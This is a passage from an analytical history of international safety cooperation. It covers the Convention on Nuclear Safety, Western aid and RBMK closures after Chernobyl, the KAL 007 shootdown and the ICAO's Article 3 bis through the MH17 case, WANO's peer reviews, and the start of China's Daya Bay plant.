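Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. The Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges them to ensure independent regulation of their plants, to improve weak ones and, where that is impossible, to plan their closure. They may consider their need for electricity and the economic cost when setting the closure date. Every three years they submit reports for other governments to question. The World Nuclear Association calls the convention an "incentive instrument", which relies on the parties' common interest in safety rather than sanctions.

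The treaty omitted penalties for practical reasons. The countries with the most worrying reactors depended on them for electricity, and could have stayed out of a treaty that threatened to close them. Western governments did not want an international body overruling their own regulators. But leaving out penalties made the treaty weak. Governments could describe their plants favourably, and the national reports did not all become public until 2017.

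After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent accidents and limit any release of radioactive material. Governments would also have to use these aims as a guide when improving existing plants. The United States, which had more old reactors than any other country, opposed the amendment, arguing among other things that ratification would be slow and would leave members bound by different texts. A diplomatic conference in February 2015 could not agree on the amendment and instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which states much the same principles but is not legally binding. Another disaster had failed to produce a stricter rule, even though Soviet secrecy and the Cold War were no longer the main obstacles.

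### Money and closures

By the early 1990s the Soviet successor states wanted to improve their reactors but could not afford to. GRS blamed the remaining faults above all on these states' economic condition. In the mid-1990s, about a quarter of the fuel in Chernobyl's two working reactors was still the old kind. The older RBMKs also had no equivalent of the strong containment building that surrounds most Western reactors, and new absorbers could not make up for that.

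At their Munich summit in July 1992, the Group of Seven leaders offered a programme of aid for Soviet-designed plants. The following year donors set up the Nuclear Safety Account at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to fund this work. Engineers also gained access that had been unthinkable a decade earlier. GRS and its French partner opened offices in Moscow and Kiev, and in 1994 specialists from eight Western countries joined Russians, Ukrainians and Lithuanians in a review of RBMK safety.

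The aid came with conditions. When Lithuania accepted a grant in 1994, it agreed not to extend its reactors' lives by replacing their worn fuel channels. Ukraine agreed in 1995 to close Chernobyl by 2000 in return for Western support, and shut the last reactor there in December 2000. The European Union made closing Ignalina a condition of Lithuania's membership, and the plant's two reactors shut down in 2004 and 2009.

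Ignalina is the clearest evidence that leverage, as well as danger, decided which reactors closed. In 1995 the void effect measured 0.8β in both of its units, about the same as in most Russian RBMKs, and according to the World Nuclear Association its second unit had safety features that others of its generation lacked. Leningrad's first unit, an older and more primitive model, ran until 2018. Russia had not applied to join the European Union, so the EU could not make closure a condition of membership, as it had for Lithuania. Russia replaced fuel channels, extended licences and retired its RBMKs at its own pace. Seven RBMKs were still running in 2026, all in Russia: two at Leningrad, two at Kursk and three at Smolensk.

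### How much the disaster explains

Earlier accidents than Chernobyl might have brought the rivals together. The 1975 accident at Leningrad involved the same type of reactor and some of the same faults, but the authorities hid it, so nobody abroad felt at risk. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was public from the start, but Blix wrote in his foreword to the IAEA's 1992 report that the Soviet Union had not acted on the accident's lessons, which included better operator training and systematic study of operating experience.

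Chernobyl differed from both in ways that make it hard to isolate a single cause. It was much worse, and Swedish instruments made it impossible to hide. It also happened only a year after Gorbachev came to power, when his policy of glasnost, or openness, was still new. That may be why the delegation to Vienna revealed much about the accident but little about the reactor's design. An earlier Soviet leadership could hardly have denied the explosion, would probably have repaired the reactors, and might well have signed the notification convention. But it seems much less likely to have appointed the Shteynberg commission or let the IAEA publish its findings.

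Shared exposure therefore explains the emergency repairs and the first treaties well, since these required Moscow only to protect itself and to promise to give warning of any future accident. It explains the fuller disclosure of 1990–92 less well, because that needed political permission, and it cannot explain why Lithuania closed its reactors while Russia kept similar ones running.

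## Korean Air Lines 007: whether public outrage produces a binding rule

A Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner less than three years before Chernobyl, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, killing all 269 people on board. Governments took eight months to agree on a treaty rule against such attacks and another fourteen years to bring it into force.

On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 was flying from New York to Seoul via Anchorage, Alaska. Soon after leaving Anchorage, it began to drift off its route because the autopilot was holding a constant magnetic heading instead of following the inertial navigation system. The crew did not notice for more than five hours. The aircraft crossed the Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin, both full of Soviet military bases, and ended up about 500 kilometres off course. An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had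 been flying near Kamchatka that night, and Soviet controllers seem to have mistaken the airliner for it.

The interceptor's pilot fired cannon bursts, but he later said the shells had no tracer, so the crew probably never saw them. He then fired two missiles. *Civil Aviation Safety in Russia* (Brisson, 2011) recounts that Moscow denied all knowledge for 48 hours, then said it had ended the flight of a spy plane whose pilot had ignored warnings. The United States gave the UN Security Council transcripts of the fighter pilot's radio messages, which Japan had intercepted. The Soviet Union vetoed the resolution that followed. Some Western governments suspended landing rights for the Soviet airline Aeroflot for up to 60 days, and the international pilots' federation recommended a boycott of the same length.

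### The gap in the law and Article 3 bis

Until 1984 the Chicago Convention contained no explicit ban on shooting at an airliner. It recognised each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace and required governments to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they wrote rules for military ones. ICAO's guidance on interception advised against using weapons but was not binding. Lawyers who thought such an attack illegal had to rely mainly on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must. The Soviet Union had already fired on another stray Korean airliner in 1978, killing two passengers.

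The ICAO Assembly adopted the new Article 3 bis on 10 May 1984 ("bis" marks an article inserted without renumbering the rest). In its first paragraph, states "recognize" that every state must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and that an interception must not endanger the people on board. The word "recognize" implies that these duties already existed, so supporters could argue that they also bound governments that never ratified the article.

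The other paragraphs protect sovereignty. A state may order an aircraft to land if it has entered without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think someone is misusing it, for instance to spy. Pilots must obey such orders, and their own governments must punish them severely if they don't. The Soviet Union wanted this kind of protection, which may help explain why it went along with the text.

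The article also leaves unchanged states' rights and duties under the UN Charter, including the right of self-defence against an armed attack. The difficulty is who decides that an airliner is part of an attack, and how sure they have to be. A 2006 Russian law lets the country's forces shoot down aircraft that terrorists are using as weapons, a case few people had in mind in 1984.

### Eight months to adopt, fourteen years to take effect

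The ICAO Council, the organisation's governing body, met in emergency session two weeks after the shootdown. It could condemn the Soviet Union and order an inquiry, but only the full Assembly could amend the treaty. The Council waited for the inquiry's report, which came out in December, and in March 1984 condemned the Soviet use of force and refusal to cooperate. An extraordinary Assembly then had to find wording that would satisfy both the governments that wanted a ban and those worried about intruders. It adopted the amendment by consensus eight months after the shootdown, which was quick for a treaty on the use of force.

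Much of the long delay that followed was procedural. An amendment to the Chicago Convention needs ratification by at least two-thirds of the members, which in this case meant 102 governments. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents needed only three and was in force a month after its adoption. Many governments probably felt little urgency about ratifying Article 3 bis, since they regarded the ban as existing law and did not intend to shoot down airliners. The Soviet Union ratified in August 1990, and the article took effect on 1 October 1998. It binds only the states that have ratified it. By Brisson's count, about 140 had done so by 2011, but the United States had not.

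### Measures that needed no treaty

ICAO moved faster when it could use its technical rules. In March 1986 the Council adopted its first comprehensive standards on intercepting civil aircraft, as an amendment to the rules of the air. They needed a two-thirds vote in the Council but no ratification. They passed only narrowly, after very long debate, and some of the material remained non-binding "special recommendations".

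The most direct response to the accident was a regional agreement. In July 1985, after three rounds of talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan signed a memorandum on air traffic control over the North Pacific, which provided for direct links between the control centres at Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East. In 1983, a Soviet officer who saw an unidentified aircraft on radar had no quick way to ask whether an airliner was missing from its route. The links gave him a way to ask, and allowed a controller in Tokyo or Anchorage to warn him first. Nobody has shot down an airliner on those routes since, but nobody had before 1983 either, so the clean record is weak evidence of how much the links helped.

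Civilian use of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, was planned before the shootdown, though the shootdown is widely supposed to be the reason for it. The system's designers had included a less precise signal for civilian users in the 1970s. On 16 September 1983 the White House announced that civil aircraft would be able to use GPS once it was operational. The plan was now a public promise by the president, which made it harder to go back on. The military still kept its advantage, because the United States deliberately degraded the civil signal until 2000.

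GPS might not have saved flight 007. The aircraft had three inertial navigation units, but the autopilot was not following them. A crew that failed to check those instruments for five hours might have failed to check a satellite receiver too. ICAO endorsed a plan for worldwide satellite-based navigation and traffic management in 1992, but the plan had many other justifications, such as the limited range of ground-based equipment.

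### The hidden flight recorders

Soviet divers found the wreckage within weeks and the authorities recovered the flight recorders, but they told nobody. Soviet memoranda that Russia released in 1992 show that the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping the recorders secret, and that Soviet ships had pretended to go on searching to mislead the Americans and the Japanese. ICAO's first inquiry therefore had to choose between theories about the navigation error without the evidence that could have settled the question. The inquiry found no sign that the crew knew they were off course or that the flight was a spying mission, but the Soviet government could still claim otherwise.

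President Boris Yeltsin called the shootdown "the criminal act of a criminal regime". In October 1992 he gave South Korea what he presented as the original recorders, but they turned out to be a copy of the cockpit tape and some empty containers. In January 1993 Russia gave the originals to ICAO, with transcripts of the conversations between the air-defence centres and the fighters.

The second inquiry, in 1993, confirmed that the aircraft had flown on a constant magnetic heading without the crew's knowledge. It also found that the Soviet forces had not followed ICAO's interception standards or made every effort to identify the aircraft before attacking. These findings settled most of the factual dispute about the navigation, but the Council did not judge the responsible state more harshly. It recalled its 1984 condemnation without repeating it, did not address compensation and urged governments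 to ratify Article 3 bis. Brisson, drawing on other air lawyers, attributes this mild response to the governments concerned wanting to protect their newly improved relations. Russia then published its own report, which blamed the Korean crew and cleared the Soviet authorities.

So the end of the Cold War released the evidence and, at the same time, reduced the appetite for using it.

### Later shootdowns

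| Flight | Deaths | Circumstances | What the government responsible admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | 269 | Stray airliner over Soviet bases | The shooting within a week; the recorders after nine years |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | US warship fighting Iranian gunboats | The shooting on the same day, with false details |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | 298 | War in eastern Ukraine | Nothing: Russia denies involvement |
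| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | 176 | Iran expecting an American attack | The shooting after three days |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | 38 | Russian air defences facing Ukrainian drones | An apology after three days; the missiles after nine months |

Iran Air 655 was the first hard test for the United States, which had led the outcry in 1983. The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas for an attacking fighter and fired two missiles at it. American officials first said that the aircraft was descending and outside its air corridor, but the navy's own investigation soon showed that both statements were wrong. The ICAO Council deplored the shootdown but did not condemn the United States. There were reasonable grounds for treating the two cases differently, since Washington had admitted the act and cooperated with the inquiry, but American influence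 may also have affected the outcome. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

The first ruling under Article 3 bis concerned Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17), which was hit by a surface-to-air missile over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case to the ICAO Council in March 2022. Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025) reports that Russia walked out of the proceedings in June 2024. In May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. It had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states. Australian Aviation's *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack* reports that the Council also ordered Russia to negotiate full reparations.

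Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. It denies involvement and also relies on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, under which the treaty does not affect states' "freedom of action" in a war. If that argument succeeds, the ban will not apply in war, when airliners are most at risk. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, argues that a state that starts a war by aggression cannot use the war to escape its duties. But he concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body had found Russia to be the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

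The ruling is narrower than its headlines suggested. In a passage Pezzano quotes, the Council reasoned that force used in accordance with the UN Charter, or military operations that respect the laws of war, do not violate Article 3 bis. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, but a commander who took proper precautions and honestly mistook an airliner for a bomber may not have broken them. This is a large gap in the rule, because airliners have usually been shot down after being misidentified.

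The ICJ judges will have to examine the facts as well as the law. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, points out that earlier appeals to the Court from the Council concerned only preliminary objections, and that Russia now challenges the Council's reliance on investigations in which the Netherlands, a party to the case, took part. In November 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). The freeze follows from the Chicago Convention, which suspends most Council decisions during an appeal. In a similar dispute over Ukraine International 752, Iran is appealing against a Council ruling in a case brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom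 (ICJ, 2025).

The damaged Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft flew from Grozny across the Caspian Sea and crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024. Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but only in October 2025 did he acknowledge that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft and promise compensation. Azerbaijan's president had publicly accused Russia of a cover-up. Russia had a valuable relationship with Azerbaijan to repair, and had much less to gain from a similar admission to the Netherlands.

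### Behaviour or blame

Some evidence suggests that the outrage of 1983 changed Soviet conduct. In May 1987 Soviet air defences tracked Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, as he flew a light aircraft to Moscow, but did not fire on him. By most accounts, commanders after 1983 needed top-level approval before they could fire on a civil aircraft. But some of them also mistook Rust for a Soviet pilot, so confusion partly explains their restraint. A small propeller aircraft also tests that restraint less than a jet over a missile base would.

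Elsewhere the norm has done little to stop shootdowns, mainly because most of them have been mistakes. Even when a government sincerely accepts that it must not attack airliners, a frightened missile crew can misread a radar screen. Closing airspace near fighting, or giving military crews a direct line to civil controllers, would protect passengers better than a stricter prohibition. But even these measures become subjects of political dispute. Vesti.az's *Россия срочно обратилась в ICAO из-за угроз гражданской авиации* reports that in September 2026 Ukraine asked ICAO to help keep all civil flights out of Russian airspace because of the danger from drones, and Russia called the Ukrainian warnings unlawful interference with civil aviation.

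The effect on blame is clearer, though it came late. In 1984 the Council could appeal only to general principles and a treaty with no explicit ban. By 2025 it could find a named state in breach of a specific article and order it to negotiate reparations. It is unclear whether Russia will ever pay. Russia has lost standing in ICAO. *Russia Doesn’t Retain Seat on ICAO Council* (Hayes, 2025) reports that it failed to win a seat on the Council, and *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026), from the Ukrainian agency УНН, reports that it did not stand in November 2026. But Russia would probably have lost those votes because of its invasion of Ukraine, even without MH17.

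The timing suggests that rivals can agree on safety even without a thaw. The Soviet Union allowed Article 3 bis to be adopted in May 1984, when relations were about as bad as they had been in twenty years. But it gave up very little, since the text confirmed its right to force intruding aircraft to land and required no admission about flight 007. Larger concessions came later. Moscow signed the North Pacific memorandum four months after Gorbachev took power, and the flight recorders were released only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

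## WANO: whether peer review works without enforcement

Governments negotiated the agreements that followed Chernobyl and flight 007, but the organisations that ran the reactors set up WANO themselves, without a treaty. WANO cannot fine a member or shut down a reactor. Soviet and American operators still agreed to let foreigners inspect their plants for mistakes, which no treaty then required.

### The American model and its outside enforcers

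The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American model for WANO, grew out of the recommendations of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, according to INPO's *Our history*. Bill Lee, the head of the utility Duke Power, led its creation. INPO sends teams to evaluate every American nuclear station about every two years, and it also accredits training programmes. It has 300 permanent staff and about 60 people on loan from the companies it evaluates, according to Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

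American executives had concluded that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase the political scientist Joseph Rees used as the title of his 1994 book on INPO. Chernobyl showed that an accident at one company's plant could hurt companies on other continents. Italians voted against nuclear power in November 1987, and Italy had given up its plants by 1990, although none was an RBMK.

INPO, however, always had outside pressure behind its reviews. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's evaluations when it sets premiums. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years, with little effect. A scathing INPO letter to the owner's board helped force out the company's top executives, but only after the shutdown.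 Peach Bottom is therefore poor evidence that peer review works by itself. WANO could copy INPO's evaluations, but it had no worldwide regulator to back them up.

### The founding in Moscow

*Update on WANO* (Pate, 2002) dates the first planning meeting to October 1987, in Paris. Top executives from 29 countries attended, and nearly all of them agreed that an international safety organisation was needed. Zack Pate ran INPO at the time and later chaired WANO.

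Nuclear operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy, led the host side, and Lord Marshall, chairman of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, became its first chairman. *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear operators, from 31 countries, had gathered to sign the charter. Marshall told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". The British government sent nobody, and a minister told Parliament that WANO was independent of government, according to Hansard (1989).

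WANO divided its work among regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, with a small coordinating office in London. Operators mostly chose a centre by geography or by the origin of their reactors, and some joined two. Romania had a Canadian reactor, so it joined Atlanta, as Canada had. China joined Tokyo as an Asian country and Paris because of its French reactors. In 2002 every member of the Moscow centre with a nuclear plant ran Soviet-designed reactors. The regional structure reduced language problems, and neither superpower's operators had to answer to a headquarters in the other's country. It also meant that engineers trained on the same machines, with the same assumptions, would often review one another.

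WANO started with visits, which were less threatening than reviews. The first exchange paired Duke Power's Catawba plant, in South Carolina, with Zaporizhzhia, in Soviet Ukraine. The two sides already had a personal connection. *The Zaporozhye ISFSI* (Marcelli and Smith, 2002) recounts that Lee went to Ukraine after Chernobyl to help plan the recovery and became friends with Vladimir Bronnikov, later Zaporizhzhia's general director. By 1993 several of the plant's fuel pools were full, and it could no longer count on Russia to take the spent fuel. Bronnikov turned to Lee, whose engineers adapted an American storage cask to the hexagonal Soviet fuel. The work took eight years, including nearly four of technical discussion before the Ukrainian regulator approved the design. The working-ties explanation predicts this kind of cooperation, though Duke was also selling a service.

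Other exchanges involved reactors that worried the West more. *The Hatch-Smolensk exchange* describes a visit by managers from a plant in the US state of Georgia to an RBMK station in the summer of 1992. Visitors also came to the United States to learn how INPO worked. In September 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved, the director of the Moscow centre watched an INPO evaluation at a plant in Nebraska. Lukowski (2017), in *Fort Calhoun Station*, writes that the director was considering a similar system for Soviet plants.

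### A review from invitation to follow-up

WANO approved a pilot programme of voluntary reviews in 1991 and sent its first team to Paks, in Hungary, the following year. Acceptance was slow. In the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), Pate recalls that there were two trial reviews in each region and that the programme was established only in about 1995. By 2002, when the world had about 200 nuclear stations, WANO had carried out 187 reviews, some of them repeats.

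Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Zaporizhzhia, described how a peer review works in Nuclear Engineering International in 2014. About six months before the visit, the station sends the reviewers its procedures, organisation charts, test schedules and analyses of past events. The team has a leader and up to 25 reviewers. The leader must have reached the level of plant manager and have at least ten years' experience. The others need at least five years' experience and a post such as shift manager. Where possible, each regional centre supplies at least one reviewer.

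The team judges the station against WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, which Kovynev compares to a description of an ideal plant. The criteria cover departments such as operations, maintenance, chemistry and training, and matters that involve several departments, such as fire protection and how well the station learns from accidents elsewhere.

The reviewers spend at least ten long working days on site. They watch maintenance jobs and crews on the control-room simulator, interview staff, check documents, and compare notes every evening. A reviewer might see a technician tick off six valves on a checklist before looking at them. That alone proves little, but if other reviewers have seen supervisors in other departments fail to correct similar shortcuts, the team may report weak supervision as an "area for improvement", WANO's term for a gap between the station's performance and excellence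 that could affect safety or reliability. For each such finding, the team sets out the supporting facts, possible consequences and likely causes.

Before leaving, the reviewers go through the findings with the station's managers so that nobody can later dispute the facts. They then present the main findings to the company's chief executive in person. Since September 2014, WANO has also given each plant a confidential grade from 1 (the best) to 5. WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, told Nuclear Engineering International that by late 2019 the grades ranged from 1 to 4.

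Much of the pressure to improve comes from other chief executives. At INPO's annual closed meeting, Pate used to show the executives every company's grade by name. WANO has been more cautious and gives each grade to the chief executive concerned. Its general meetings, held every two years, are also closed, and Prozesky said in 2017 that executives there discussed the industry's performance openly, which "helps to apply peer pressure". But in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017), he was still encouraging executives to discuss their grades with one another.

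A smaller team, often including some of the original reviewers, returns after about two years to check whether the station has fixed the problems. In between, the regional centre can send specialists to help. If the station has done nothing, WANO can tell the chief executive, but it cannot order a repair.

### What the indicators measure

WANO also compares plants by numbers. Its performance indicators include:

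- the share of its maximum output that a plant was able to produce;
- the share it lost to unplanned stoppages;
- the total radiation dose to its workers;
- their rate of ordinary industrial accidents;
- the number of automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is close to a year's running.

WANO combines its performance indicators into a weighted index. Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the worst-performing quarter of the world's reactors had risen from 42.5 points in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. Over the same period, the world's reactors became about nine per cent more available, which he said was equivalent to adding more than 40 reactors. He attributed the gains to managers who saw their plants in the bottom quarter and called better plants for advice, and said WANO had to do little more than run the database.

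These are large improvements, but it is hard to say how much WANO contributed to them. Every operator was a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The number of reactors reporting grew from 373 to 428, so the bottom quarter in 2001 did not consist of the same plants as in 1990. A plant also earns more money when it runs without interruption, so its managers would have wanted fewer interruptions even without WANO.

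Outsiders could not check the figures either. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, told Pate that foreign regulators seemed to suspect operators of manipulating such indicators. Pate replied that WANO compared data across plants and sometimes checked the data during reviews, and that it had found errors but no apparent cases of deliberate misreporting.

The indicators are also least informative about the most serious accidents. One of Meserve's colleagues observed that by 2002 the curves were flattening out, because most plants were already doing well. A reactor can run for years without an automatic shutdown even if its emergency generators are in a basement that could flood.

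### A reputation collective or a certification club

Ding and Li (2026) contrast the reputation collective, which helps its weakest members, with the certification club, which sets entry standards and denies its benefits to firms that fail them. IATA's registry of audited airlines is close to a club. The two kinds should differ in three ways:

| | Certification club | Reputation collective |
|---|---|---|
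| Who gets in | Firms that already meet the standard | Every firm whose accident could hurt the others |
| Who learns the results | Outsiders, who at least learn which firms passed | Members only |
| What happens to a weak member | It loses the benefits until it improves | It gets more help |

WANO looks like a collective on the first two points. It admitted RBMK operators at the start, when their reactors were the most feared in the world, and it keeps its grades secret. Universal membership is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because an organization with very low standards would also include every operator.

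How WANO uses its staff is a better test, and the evidence is mixed. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, its strategy for 2018–2022 gave priority to newcomers and to plants "further away from excellence", as the theory predicts. But Prozesky admitted in 2019 that reviews were taking up a lot of WANO's resources, some of which would have to move into support. For much of its history, then, WANO put a lot of effort into assessing its members, which a club would also do.

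The theory also suggests why WANO resists publishing its grades. Strong operators help weak ones because the public cannot tell them apart. Publishing the grades would push WANO towards becoming a certification club, because a company with a 1 could advertise it and would have less reason to care about a company with a 4.

### Secrecy and the power to expel

WANO's defence of secrecy, as Prozesky put it, is that it lets reviewers be franker. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish reviews, as the IAEA does with its own, and decided against it.

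WANO's decision to keep its reviews secret harms people who live near a badly run plant, because they cannot learn what the reviewers found. In 2002 Meserve asked Pate about plans to extend the lives of Russia's oldest reactors. Pate praised Russia's pressurised-water reactors as rugged, and Meserve said he would not ask about the RBMKs. Defenders of WANO can answer that informing the public is the regulator's job. That is a good answer in a country with a strong regulator, but Pate conceded at the same meeting that regulators in some countries lacked independence or authority. In those countries, a secret WANO review may be the only frank assessment of a plant.

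Expulsion is not much of a threat either. If WANO expelled its worst member, the reactors would keep running, an accident would still harm the other members, and they would no longer hear about the plant's problems. Weak operators can work this out, so the remaining pressure on them is embarrassment in front of their peers. That probably matters more to the head of a company that cares about its standing abroad than to one who answers only to a ministry.

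Operators can also decline to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several American nuclear startups are balking at INPO membership. An accident at one of their reactors would hurt the established companies, and the startups benefit from the industry's safety record whether or not they join. This is the free-rider problem in the shared-exposure explanation, and it has appeared in the United States, where the idea of mutual hostages began.

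### Fukushima and the changes after it

The most damaging objection is that members have had serious failures anyway. In August 2002, three months after Pate reassured the NRC about WANO's data, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted it had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants for years. These were safety records required in Japan, not WANO's indicators, but the falsification suggests that Pate trusted his members' integrity too much. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, about three times the height the plant's defences were designed for.

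WANO's reviews were badly suited to catching this because they covered how people ran a plant, not how it was designed. The same restriction would have kept reviewers from examining the design of Chernobyl's control rods, one of the main causes of the accident that led operators to found WANO. WANO's exchange of operating experience might have helped more, since an honest report on the 1975 accident at Leningrad, for example, could have warned the staff at Chernobyl.

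WANO responded to Fukushima with a commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes the resulting changes. Each member must now host a review every four years, whereas WANO had previously aimed for one every six. Company headquarters are reviewed separately every six years, because decisions about money and staff are made there. WANO also introduced the confidential grade and began sending members' chief executives a short factual report when something newsworthy happens at a plant. Rosatom's *Safety is the Staff of Life* adds that membership fees and the number of regional staff were to rise.

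WANO also opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 to review new reactors before they start up (WANO 2019). Such reviews may be the most likely to work, because an operator can fix a problem more cheaply before loading fuel. Prozesky said that early review teams had often found problems that needed fixing before startup, but that this was no longer the norm because WANO had started helping new operators sooner.

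WANO's reviewers now check whether an operator properly looks after the features on which the reactor's safety depends, but they still do not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. For example, they might notice that a flood door is in poor repair, but the operator and its regulator still decide whether the sea wall is high enough.

Most of these changes made reviews more frequent and harder to avoid, but none gave WANO the power to impose penalties. Common criteria have not produced uniform practice. Zhou, Luo and Lee compared how Japan, China and South Korea use operating experience and train staff, and found only partial harmonisation.

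### Ukraine, the Moscow centre and Zaporizhzhia since 2022

Politics was interfering with reviews before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2019 Prozesky said that some WANO employees had been unable to join review teams because of their own countries' policies, and that international tension was beginning to "get in the way" of WANO's mission.

Ukraine's state nuclear operator, Energoatom, had begun moving away from the Moscow centre before Russia's 2022 invasion. In 2017 the Paris and Moscow centres reviewed its Rivne plant together, the first joint review by two centres. In October 2019 Energoatom agreed with both centres that Paris would handle its reviews from 2022 (World Nuclear News, *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*). On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion, WANO's governors transferred the company and all its plants to Paris (Interfax, *World Association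 of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The closed Chernobyl plant, which has a separate membership, followed in July (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022).

Ukraine left the Moscow centre but stayed in WANO. Russia's operator also stayed, and its chief was still a WANO governor in 2026. The shared-exposure explanation predicts this, because a Russian accident would harm other operators no less in wartime than in peacetime. But membership alone does not show how much operators cooperate. WANO gives outsiders no information about individual reviews, so they cannot tell how often Western and Russian engineers still inspect each other's plants.

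Zaporizhzhia, the Soviet plant in WANO's first exchange, is the hardest case. Russian forces have held it since early March 2022, before WANO transferred it to its Paris centre. In October 2022 Vladimir Putin decreed its transfer to Russian control, and Ukraine called the decree "null and void", according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine, Russia and control of Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant*. Russia set up its own company to run the plant and appointed its director. World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership* reports that Energoatom was setting aside bonuses for workers who refused to transfer to the Russian company.

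A WANO review begins with an invitation from an operator that controls its plant, and Energoatom does not control Zaporizhzhia. Arranging a review through the Russian company would mean treating the seizure as legitimate. A certification club could have suspended the Russian operator, but WANO did not. Expelling the Russians would not have returned the plant to Energoatom, and it would have cut WANO off from the operator of the seven remaining RBMKs. In a statement in April 2026, WANO said, without naming a state, that military activity had put nuclear plants at risk, and it endorsed the IAEA's principles for protecting them. The outside experts stationed at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 came from the IAEA, and they could enter only because Russia let them in.

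## China's nuclear plants: who raised the standard

When Chernobyl exploded, China had no nuclear power plants in operation. It was building one small reactor at Qinshan, near Shanghai, and planned to buy two large ones from France. Its nuclear regulator was about two years old. By July 2025 China had 59 reactors in operation, second only to the United States, and no serious accident at any of them is publicly known. WANO's reviewers can claim some of the credit, as can the foreign companies that sold China reactors, the Chinese regulator, and the leaders who slowed construction after Fukushima.

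### A French plant with customers in Hong Kong

Framatome, the French reactor builder, had licensed its technology from the American company Westinghouse, so the United States had a say in any sale to China. *From Chooz to the Ling'ao NPP* (Chen and Li, 2024) recounts that American officials worried in 1978 that China would use the technology in submarines or to make more plutonium. China did not yet belong to the IAEA and refused the inspections the Americans wanted. France told the United States that it would deliver a finished plant, which would make it harder for China to acquire sensitive technology. The United States agreed not to object if China promised in writing to use the reactors only for peaceful purposes.

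That plan lapsed in 1979, but China revived it for Daya Bay, about 50 kilometres from Hong Kong. Construction began in 1987, and both reactors were operating commercially by 1994.

A buyer has to understand a reactor well to run it, so the French ended up teaching a great deal. A core group of 115 engineers trained for more than three years. They studied reactor theory and French, practised on simulators, and then shadowed the staff of a French power station. Both Électricité de France (EDF), the French state utility, and the Chinese regulator had to certify them. The Chinese licence lapsed after two years unless the holder retrained and requalified. In The Standard's *Top marks for milestone power plant 30 years on* (2024), the head of the Hong Kong utility CLP put the cost of training abroad at about $260,000 a person.

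EDF's people did most of the testing on the plant's first reactor, and Chinese staff did most of it on the second, according to Chen and Li. EDF had 100 experts on site at the peak. At the next plant, Ling Ao, it supplied several dozen engineers to assist and advise local managers (EDF's *Daya Bay Lingao*).

Hong Kong owned a quarter of Daya Bay and was to take about 70 per cent of its electricity. Before Chernobyl, most people there had seen the project as a good sign for the city's future. Afterwards, opponents collected what they said were a million signatures against it, and members of Hong Kong's legislature toured plants in Europe, the United States and Japan, according to a British official draft, *Daya Bay Nuclear Power Station*. The Chinese minister of nuclear industry rejected the petition (*Daya bay born into controversy*, South China Morning Post). Deng Xiaoping, China's leader,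 said in July 1986 that the decision to build would stand but the government would pay full attention to safety. Chen and Li think the alarm led to a safer plant. The Chinese regulator also signed a letter of intent with its French counterpart to cooperate on the safety assessment (*Guangdong nuclear power station project at Daya Bay*, Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1986).

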